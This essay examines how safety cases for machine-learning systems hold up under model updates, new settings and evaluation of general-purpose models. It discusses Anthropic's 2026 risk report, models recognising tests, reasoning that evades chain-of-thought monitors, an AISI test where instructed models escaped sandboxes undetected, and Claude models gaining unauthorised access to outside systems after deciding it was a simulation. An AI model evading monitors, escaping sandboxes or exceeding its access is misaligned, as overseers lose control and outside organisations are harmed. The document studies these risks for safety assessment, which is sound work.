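Most experiments on monitoring use artificial haze, noise or missing data, introduced at a known moment. They show that the methods meet their mathematical guarantees, but not how often a monitor would have given enough warning of a real failure.

Researchers could test whether monitors detect broken assumptions in time by replaying data from systems whose performance was later found to have fallen. They would feed each monitor the original data in the order it arrived and release the labels only when they would have become available. For every failure, they would record when the assumption broke, when the monitor raised an alarm, and when the first serious harm occurred or would have occurred. They would also need to include long periods in which nothing went wrong, to count false alarms, and fix every threshold before looking at the data. Most importantly,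 some of the failures should have causes that the monitor's designers had not prepared for.

The key measure is the share of failures in which the alarm comes early enough for the planned response. If that share were high at a tolerable rate of false alarms, developers could reasonably release a system with some assumptions unsettled and monitor them. If it were high only for failures that develop over weeks, such as those caused by a gradual change in patients, then developers of a self-driving car would need to deal with sudden dangers before release, through narrow operating limits or a backup that doesn't depend on recognising those dangers. The evidence so far suggests the second case. Developers can detect slow declines if they pay for labels and the system's own use doesn't distort those labels, but nobody can yet say how many unfamiliar inputs a detector will catch on the road.

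## Does the evidence survive a changed model or a new setting?

When a team finds a broken assumption, it usually retrains the model on new data. The safety case then contains test results for a model that is no longer in the car. A company that expands to another city has a similar problem, because it keeps the model but its test results were collected elsewhere.

IEC 61508, the standard for industrial electronics, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and the conditions of use were identical. Under this rule, a company that updates its cars every month would never have more than a month of evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this rule may be too harsh, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does.

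### Why a small update can change any answer

When programmers change conventional software, they trace which other parts use the changed code and retest those. The rest behaves as before. In a neural network, the same parameters help to produce the output for every image, so there is no such boundary. Suppose developers train a pedestrian detector on one more image, *a*, which shows a scooter rider. Training moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error *L* on that image. The output *f* for an unrelated image *x* then changes by about

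Δ*f*(*x*) ≈ −η ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*L*(*a*)

Here η is the size of the training step. The two gradients, marked ∇, list how strongly each parameter affects the output for *x* and the error on *a*. The change is zero only if the products of the matching entries add up to zero. One step usually has a tiny effect, but retraining takes many steps, and the detector may then miss a pedestrian it only just detected before.

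Bloomfield and colleagues see a weakness in arguments about updated systems because engineers may be unable to trace a change in a learned component to particular requirements. They suggest compensating with more testing, including regression tests, which repeat old tests to check that nothing has got worse. They also recommend releasing the update in stages.

Updating a car's learned model can make other parts of the car less effective, even if those parts haven't changed. Zhao and colleagues point out that a new version changes how often the car has failures that its safety subsystem can handle and failures that it can't. In an invented example, the old model made 100 dangerous errors a year and the safety subsystem caught 99. The new model makes only 20, but they are of a less familiar kind and the subsystem catches 15. Accidents rise from one a year to five, even though the model makes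 fewer errors.

### Right answers that updates lose

A negative flip is a case that a model gets right before an update and wrong after it. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images without changing the average accuracy. Even replacing an early network, AlexNet, with a far more accurate one caused negative flips on about 3% of images. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on the old and new data together, the usual way to add data, also causes many negative flips.

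Recent language models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human assessors' grades of how relevant passages are to search queries with grades from successive versions of several models, keeping the instructions the same between versions. When Google's Gemini Flash Lite went from version 3.1 to 3.5, its overall agreement with the assessors rose, but 5.7% of its grades went from right to wrong. The effect of an update also depended on the instructions. On one data set, the change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 56% to 36% with one set of instructions and raised it from 39% to 45% with another. An application's owner therefore can't rely on the supplier's claim that a new version is better.

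In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signs that an update would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They studied five updates of small open models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and each update lost 10 to 17 of those. Low confidence in the new model was the best warning for multiple-choice questions. For programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the new answer helped more often. No signal was best everywhere. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model produced a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right.

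Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised a new model for departing from the old one, especially where the old one had been right. This cut negative flips from 6.4% of images to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed at about 30%. The share of the new model's errors that the old model had not made therefore fell from about 21% to 8%.

Negative flips, which are inputs the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, matter when a team wants to keep old evidence without repeating the work. For example, a company may have retrained its pedestrian detector after an accident until it reliably found people in wheelchairs, and the next update could undo that. Negative flips don't matter if the safety case limits only the average miss rate and the team measures that rate again on a representative sample, because the claim doesn't depend on which pedestrians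 the detector misses.

Comparing two versions of a model takes fairly little labelling, because only the cases where they differ can change the error rate. The new error rate equals the old one, minus the share of cases the update corrected, plus the share it made wrong. If two versions of a detector differ on 500 images out of 100,000, people need to label only those 500 to learn how the miss rate has changed on that sample. Estimating the new rate in current conditions still requires a representative sample and an old rate that is right for those conditions.

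### Transfer assurance

Researchers at York want the amount of new safety work to match the size of the change. Under their AMLAS method, a developer would otherwise have to repeat all six stages after any retraining. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes three steps instead.

The first two steps resemble Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method. Developers derive monitors from the finished safety case, and when a monitor sets off a trigger, they decide whether restricting the system is enough. If it isn't, they plan the retraining and the new safety work together to preserve as much of the case as possible. They carry out both in the third step.

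The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep many layers of a network frozen and retrain only the others. Picardi and colleagues suggest that frozen layers and old data may need no new assurance, while developers must justify how they collected and labelled any new data. For a pedestrian detector that has to learn about scooter riders, the work might divide like this:

| Part of the safety case | After the retraining |
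|---|---|
| Requirements for the whole vehicle | Stay, unless the use of the car changes |
| Old images and labels | Stay, except where developers relabel riders once marked as pedestrians |
| New images of scooters | Need a full justification |
| Frozen layers | May stay |
| Accuracy of the final output | Needs new tests, for pedestrians as well as scooters |
| Monitors | Need revision and a new justification |

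A team that freezes some layers and retrains the rest still has to repeat the output tests in full. The frozen layers produce the same values as before, but the retrained layers turn those values into an answer for every image, so a change meant for scooters can also affect the results for pedestrians. Repeating the tests takes little work once the images have labels. Most of the work saved by freezing layers is in not having to defend the old data again.

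Transfer assurance is still a proposal. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for assuring only part of an incrementally trained model. There is also no guidance on whether a team with a weak result for one group should collect more data, label the group separately or narrow the claim.

### Moving a driving record to a new setting

A change of setting is simpler in one respect, because the model stays the same, but its performance can still drop. Epic's sepsis model, for instance, performed much worse at the University of Michigan's hospital than Epic had reported.

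*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* examines how much a failure-free record should count after such a move. In its example, a self-driving car stays in one city while the season changes from winter to summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the chance of failure per scenario is at most 1 in 10,000. She is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, fall from 14% of the total to 9%, although it takes judgement to get from those shares to 90%. She wants to show that the chance of failure in summer is at most 1 in 1,000.

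The paper reports a conservative confidence of 0.844 with 200 failure-free scenarios in summer and none in winter. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter raise it to about 0.899. The paper estimates that these 1,000 replace only about 120 summer scenarios, and that the benefit levels off as more failure-free winter scenarios are added.

The paper omits the proof, and these figures appear to be too high, because the following prior fits all of the assessor's beliefs and gives lower ones:

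| Prior probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Probability after 1,000 winter and 200 summer successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 84.7% |
| 10% | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 0% |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 4.1% |
| 10% | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 11.2% |

With this prior, the confidence is 0.827 without a winter record and 0.847 with one. The 1,000 winter scenarios count for about as much as 160 summer ones, which supports the paper's main point that an old record counts for much less than a new one of the same length.

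With this prior, however, confidence peaks at about 0.858 after some 2,200 winter scenarios and then declines. After 10,000 it is about 0.755, lower than with no winter record. This happens because winter successes make it less likely that the car is bad in both seasons, but also make it more likely that it never fails in winter and is unsafe in summer.

### When the system is supposed to be better

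That calculation holds the model fixed, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. Earlier research by Zhao and colleagues did cover updates, using one formula for both a new city and a new version of the car. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which gives 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If she is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if she is 80% confident, about 170 million. For 90% confidence, the same formula gives roughly 115 million.

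The last two figures are larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch, because the calculation for the old version assumed 90% prior confidence that it met the developers' very strict target, whereas the assessor knows only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. In this formula, too, an extremely long record for the old version eventually increases the number of new miles required.

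Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this odd effect with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe, with probability φ, that the new system is no worse than the old one *whatever the old one's failure rate is*. Excellent results from the old system then no longer suggest that the new one is worse. As the old system's record grows, the lowest confidence rises towards a ceiling. The formula for an unchanged system gives this ceiling when φ replaces the prior confidence θ and only the new system's trials are counted. With φ at 0.9 and the other numbers from the winter example, the ceiling is about 0.915.

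Whether it is reasonable to assume that the new system is no worse than the old one depends on the kind of change. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor. The new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed, so it is no worse, however good the old one was. They contrast this with a replacement from a better development process, which is usually an improvement but may not be in a particular case.

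A retrained model looks more like the second case. Negative flips are failures that the old model did not have, and a few are enough to make the new model worse if the old one was nearly perfect. The stronger assumption is therefore better suited to protection that engineers add around a model than to changes to the model itself.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using what is known about the old system's reliability as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be better. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 trials. An assessor who used that prior for the new system would expect about one failure in 2.3 million trials after seeing it succeed 1,000 times. But suppose the new system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail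 once in 1,000 trials. A bad version of it is then better than a bad old system but much harder to expose, and after the same 1,000 successes the assessor should expect about one failure in 3,700 trials.

### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Under its 510(k) process, a manufacturer must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires another submission. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application instead.

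Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, the plan should describe the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on data from new hospitals. For each change, the plan should set out a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass criteria, and the release. It should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might combine.

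Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. It could retrain an adult sepsis model under the plan, but not adapt it for children. An update that fails the tests can't go out under the plan. To guard against gradual drift, the law also requires a manufacturer that claims its device is equivalent to one with such a plan to compare it with the version the FDA authorised, not with a later update.

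The FDA's summaries can show that a device has one of these plans, but manufacturers generally keep the records of individual updates themselves. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many updates the plans have allowed, how many failed their tests, or how many caused problems later.

The arrangement depends heavily on the pass criteria. If a plan requires only that average accuracy doesn't fall, an update can pass while making results worse for a small group of patients. A manufacturer that tries many candidate updates will also find some that pass by luck. *BRIDGE* (2026) addresses this second problem with a gate that decides whether to accept each update. The gate puts an upper bound on the share of accepted updates that are false improvements, meaning that they don't improve the chosen measure on a locked reference set. The evidence so far covers models for tabular data, and the bound for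 real data applies only to the data sets in the study.

### Comparing predictions with full retests

Developers could find out how far evidence transfers by running full and partial reassessments in parallel for a while. After each update, one team would use transfer assurance to decide which claims still hold. Another would retest every claim from scratch, without seeing the first team's answer. The main result would be the share of claims that the first team kept and the second team refuted. For a new city or hospital, developers would predict the system's results there from the old results and the expected mix of cases, and record the prediction before measuring the actual results.

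The same records would show whether assessors who are 90% confident that a change makes things no worse are right at least 90% of the time. To support that rate with 95% confidence, a company would need 29 such changes in a row, none of which makes things worse. To support a rate of 99%, it would need 299, or about 25 years of monthly updates. Companies would have to pool their records by type of change and agree beforehand how large a decline counts as worse, since nobody can measure very small ones.

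Developers could safely keep much of a safety case through an update if partial reviews missed almost nothing that full retests found. If partial reviews often missed important failures, the strict rule in IEC 61508 would be right for learned models, and developers would have to update less often or pay for full retests.

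## Do tests of general-purpose models predict their behaviour in use?

A full retest after each update is useful only if its results predict how the system behaves in ordinary use. For a pedestrian detector, that depends mainly on whether the test images resemble those it receives on the road. For a general-purpose model, it also depends on whether the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

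Assumptions about data, operating conditions and stability are harder to justify too. People use the same model for tasks as different as tax questions and server maintenance, so nobody can list its operating conditions or estimate the share of use that falls outside the tests. Kläs and colleagues needed that estimate for their stop-sign detector. A test set also cannot represent uses that nobody has thought of yet. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often lack settled right answers as well. Developers may instead argue that a model is no worse than an existing system, even if nobody ever certified that system. A model's risks can also change when someone gives it a new prompt or new tools, or trains it further.

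### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues under these conditions. Although it is not a safety case, its section on misalignment consists of numbered claims and the evidence for them. The report mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased and somewhat more capable model.

Misalignment here means internal reasoning that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, and that could affect what the model does. Anthropic is concerned that a misaligned model with wide access inside an organisation could contribute to a catastrophe. It considers eight ways this could happen, including the model sabotaging safety research and running copies of itself that nobody controls.

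The report distinguishes misalignment that Anthropic already knows about from two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so training or tests should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is

*R* = *P* × *H* × *U*

where *P* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *H* is the harm to expect if it does, and *U* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The claims are mostly reasons to think that one of these factors is small.

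| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, they are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known misbehaviour has mostly served the task in hand, with no sign of concealment |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, the training process, and an alignment assessment |
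| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the same evidence, and the number of steps a model would have to get right |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably need several attempts, and monitoring would catch at least one |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate harm from pervasive misalignment | Much the same safeguards, with less confidence |
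| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | The eight pathways are the best list Anthropic could make |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It is difficult to insert without detection, and few people have a motive |

"Covert capabilities" are a model's abilities to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Claim 1 matters most because much of the other evidence is that nobody has seen anything worse, which is reassuring only if a model couldn't hide it. In an invented example, suppose that before testing, a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous fault. If the tests catch 90% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If the model can hide its fault so well that the tests catch only 10%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

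In his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. He accepts Claim 1 for current models but rejects Claim 6. He argues that if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic's checks have already missed it, so there is little reason to expect the company to have mitigated the harm. In the formula, *U* has to be estimated for a model that has already got past the tests, which makes *U* larger.

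Anthropic names four weaknesses in its own argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Any of these could be true without changing the report's results. Based on the first six claims, Anthropic considers the risk from naturally arising misalignment along the eight pathways "very low", but it settled on "low" because of increased uncertainty. In Claim 8, Anthropic separately rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", so, as Mowshowitz points out, the overall rating could not have been lower.

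### Experience with earlier models

Claims 3 and 4 rest partly on extrapolation from earlier models. Anthropic found no severe pervasive misalignment in those models and trained the new ones in much the same way, so it concludes that the new ones are unlikely to have any. It makes a similar argument about context-dependent misalignment, but that argument is weaker because earlier models could more easily have had this kind of misalignment without anyone noticing.

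This record is short. If ten earlier models had no severe fault, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of such models have one. Even this assumes that the models are independent trials and that the tests would have found every fault. But the models closely resemble one another, which makes the extrapolation plausible but also means that they could all share an undiscovered flaw.

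The argument also depends on each model being similar to the last. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could argue that the model was similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was much larger, and Mowshowitz compares it to several release cycles at once. Model 2 is only a modest advance on Mythos 5, so experience with Mythos 5 is a better guide to Model 2 than experience with Opus 4.6 was to Mythos Preview.

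Claim 3 also draws on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned. Their misbehaviour was easy to notice, which suggests that misalignment that arose unintentionally would be too. Anthropic became less confident of this after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### What changed between the reports

Anthropic's earlier reports relied more on what its models couldn't do. Anthropic (2025) assessed the evidence up to August 2025 in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. In its February *Risk Report* (2026) and the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic put its prior expectations first and the alignment assessment second.

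| Assumption | Pilot, 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unreliable at complex tasks | A main claim, for work beyond tens of minutes | Part of the argument that the model can't undermine its assessment | No longer a main claim, though a related point supports Claim 4 |
| The model can't conceal misbehaviour | It can't reliably hide its reasoning, even on request | It can't undermine the alignment assessment | It is "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" |
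| The model has no dangerous goals | It is unlikely to have stable ones | Current training is relatively unlikely to produce coherent ones | Separate claims for known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment |

The assumption about complex tasks weakened most. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When a model passes nearly every test, its developer can't cite the model's failures as a safeguard, and can't tell from the scores how much more capable the next model is.

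The claim about concealment weakened from "can't" to "unlikely". Claims 7 and 8 appear to be new. Claim 7 is welcome because any argument organised around a list of pathways assumes that the list is long enough, and Anthropic now states that assumption as a claim open to challenge. Mowshowitz challenges it on the grounds that precautions against eight dangers show little about a ninth. The risk ratings also became less reassuring. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written for Mythos Preview in April, rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

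Outside reviewers used the same assumptions. When METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot, its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't make obvious. It still thought this unlikely, because of experience with previous models and because Opus 4's capabilities were limited, a reason that has weakened with every release since.

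### When a model recognises a test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as real use and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 80% of tests correctly and all real use correctly. The model will then misbehave in 0.28% of test runs, but in 1% of real use.

A developer can try to correct for this by excluding runs in which the model mentions being tested. Anthropic did something similar for a July 2026 post on its alignment blog. It found signs of evaluation awareness in some audit runs and chose its main case studies from runs where the model didn't mention a test, but it warned that this precaution was far from enough. In the invented example, if the model comments on half of the tests it recognises, the remaining runs show a rate of 0.4%, still well below 1%.

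A model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, describes cases in which the model's output looked ordinary, but a tool that translates its internal activity into words produced descriptions of a test. In a scenario about a darknet marketplace, the tool described an adversarial safety evaluation. The model refused to help, and the notes attribute the refusal to genuine ethical grounds, so a model that recognises a test isn't necessarily behaving well just because it is being tested.

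Anthropic concludes in its August report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the alignment assessment. This may be right for an average model, but the safety argument depends on how a dangerous one would behave. A dangerous model has more reason to look for signs of a test and act on them, so the tests are probably least accurate for such models. Mowshowitz makes the same objection, and adds that context-dependent misalignment may be just as dangerous as pervasive misalignment, since it could appear when the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

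### When a model takes the real world for a test

Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

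A letter from Rep. Casar's office to Anthropic quotes the company's account of one incident, in which Mythos 5 recognised that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Fully simulated tests may therefore make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. But a model that has learned to treat strange situations as tests may also do real damage when it encounters such a situation outside a laboratory.

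*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards. Its tests had therefore found the right kinds of fault, but nobody had used them to predict the incidents.

Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents. It began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged by the search, and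 found nothing else of similar or worse severity. This is fairly strong evidence that those records contain no more incidents of that type, but much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that doesn't involve the internet.

### Passing once and passing every time

Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use may be less reliable than its score suggests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they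 had the ability but didn't always use it.

These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Each family began with a question that at least one of five slightly older models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in perceiving pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also tested single answers rather than agents that work through many steps.

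If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 74% chance of getting ten steps right in a row. In a safety case, a single clean run of each test therefore doesn't show that a model will always behave as it should.

Inconsistency also weakens arguments that a model is *unable* to do something dangerous. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task on 3% of tries will usually fail a single test, but over 100 independent tries it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To claim inability, a developer therefore has to test repeatedly and report the model's best result, rather than the worst result, which should be reported for a claim of good behaviour.

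### Reading the model's reasoning

Many general-purpose models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs of bad intent, which has given developers an advantage that makers of pedestrian detectors lack. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading laboratories and institutes, describes this as a "unique opportunity" for safety, though an imperfect one.

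*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The last is that the monitor catches the harm. That depends on the model needing to write its reasoning down and on the text reflecting what the model is doing. Even a perfect monitor will miss the dangerous part of a task if the model can do that part without writing anything.

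In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported an encouraging result: models were bad at shaping their written reasoning on request. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026) was less encouraging. It found that models that predict text better before further training can do more without visible reasoning, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes.

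Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. They also call monitorability "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases. A safety case that relies on reading the model's reasoning therefore depends on a limitation of current models that ordinary progress removes. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that every leading laboratory should publish how its models' skill at predicting text relates to what they can do without visible reasoning, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then see the assumption weakening before it fails.

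The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. The article adds that recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

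AISI also instructed models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs and escaped without an alarm in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models escaped undetected in less than 15% of the attempts they carried out. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The experiment measures whether models can escape when instructed to, so it doesn't show how often they would try on their own.

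Both findings are directly relevant to Claim 1, which rests mainly on models being bad at reasoning silently and at disguising their actions. They don't refute it, because GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2 are not the models that Anthropic assessed in August. But Anthropic could not simply copy the claim into a report on the newer models. Like the assumption about night driving, the claim needs an expiry date, and a few months may be too long for these models.

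### Whether the layers fail together

The developers' best defence is that they don't rely on any single piece of evidence. In support of Claim 3, Anthropic gives one argument that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", two that it is "somewhat unlikely", and an alignment assessment that again finds it "unlikely". It concludes from all four that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Developers also use several layers of safeguards, including transcript reviews, limits on what models can reach, and classifiers that block dangerous actions. AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) agreed that existing techniques largely worked well for the systems of the time.

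This reasoning is sound if the layers fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss a dangerous fault 10% of the time, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has some ability that defeats all three checks, and that otherwise each check independently misses about 5.3% of faults. Each check still misses 10% of faults overall, but all three now fail together about 5% of the time, fifty times as often. Testing the checks one by one would not reveal the difference.

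Evidence from earlier models, the alignment assessment and the monitoring of transcripts could share a weakness of this kind, since all three become weaker if models can hide what they are doing. AISI lists more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and notes that techniques that look separate depend on properties that may not last, such as text-based reasoning and a limited ability to game tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that it is also common to have one leading model monitor another. Two models with similar training may overlook the same things.

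The same question arises with repeated attempts. Anthropic argues under Claim 5 that a model would have to try several times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would probably catch it at least once. If a monitor detects 20% of attempts, and detections are independent, it has an 89% chance of detecting at least one of ten. But if it always misses a particular kind of attempt, it won't detect a model that repeats that kind, however many times the model tries.

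A layer may also be missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's admission, in the August report, that its filters against biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. The filters belong to a different part of Anthropic's argument, but the lapse shows that a safety case can include a safeguard that isn't running.

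Outside review is also a layer, but it is independent only if the reviewers have their own evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August claims for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the report can find bad reasoning but not mistakes in the underlying data. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it required no redactions. Anthropic's report also contains a review by Claude, which raised a useful concern that training might be fitted too closely to the assessment. But if Claude were misaligned, the misalignment would affect its review as well as other evidence.

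### How to find out

Developers could measure shared failure directly by planting faults. One team would train models with many kinds of hidden misbehaviour, and other teams would run every check on all the models without knowing which had faults. They would then report how often all the checks missed the same fault. The failure-free bound applies here too, so a developer would need 59 independent cases without a shared miss to support a joint miss rate below 5%, and far more for a stricter limit. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

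To learn whether tests predict behaviour in use, developers would have to predict the rate of each kind of misbehaviour, such as agents exceeding their permissions, and deposit those predictions with an outside body before each release. After release, reviewers would compare the predictions with the rates in a random sample of real transcripts, with protection for users' privacy. To show with 95% confidence that a kind of misbehaviour occurs no more than once in 10,000 conversations, they would need to examine about 30,000 conversations without finding a case. Reviewers would also need evidence beyond the transcripts, because a model that can hide its intentions from a monitor can also hide them from a reviewer.

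Developers could check evaluation awareness in the same programme by mixing test transcripts with real ones and measuring how well the model tells them apart. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing. Since a model might hide this ability, developers should also compare its answers with readings of its internal activity.

Releases with a large jump in ability would be the most informative, because extrapolation from earlier models is weakest for them. If the predictions held through several such jumps and the checks rarely failed together, developers would have good grounds for using test results in a safety case. If misbehaviour in use regularly exceeded the predictions, developers would have to base the case on limits on what a model can access, which don't depend on how it behaves in a test.

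## Who has to act when an assumption fails?

Checking a developer's predictions against real use would expose many false assumptions, but somebody then has to restrict or repair the system. Several organisations shared responsibility for the safety case of the Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006, and nobody restricted or repaired it. Leaking fuel caught fire on an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

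According to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. According to the passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, fatally undermined the process.

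The claim that the aircraft was "safe anyway" relied on the operating record, without any of the calculations and without allowing for changes to the aircraft. One of the fire hazards came from equipment added for refuelling in the air, and the fire broke out after the aircraft had refuelled that way. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a careful safety case would have identified the hazards and prevented the loss.

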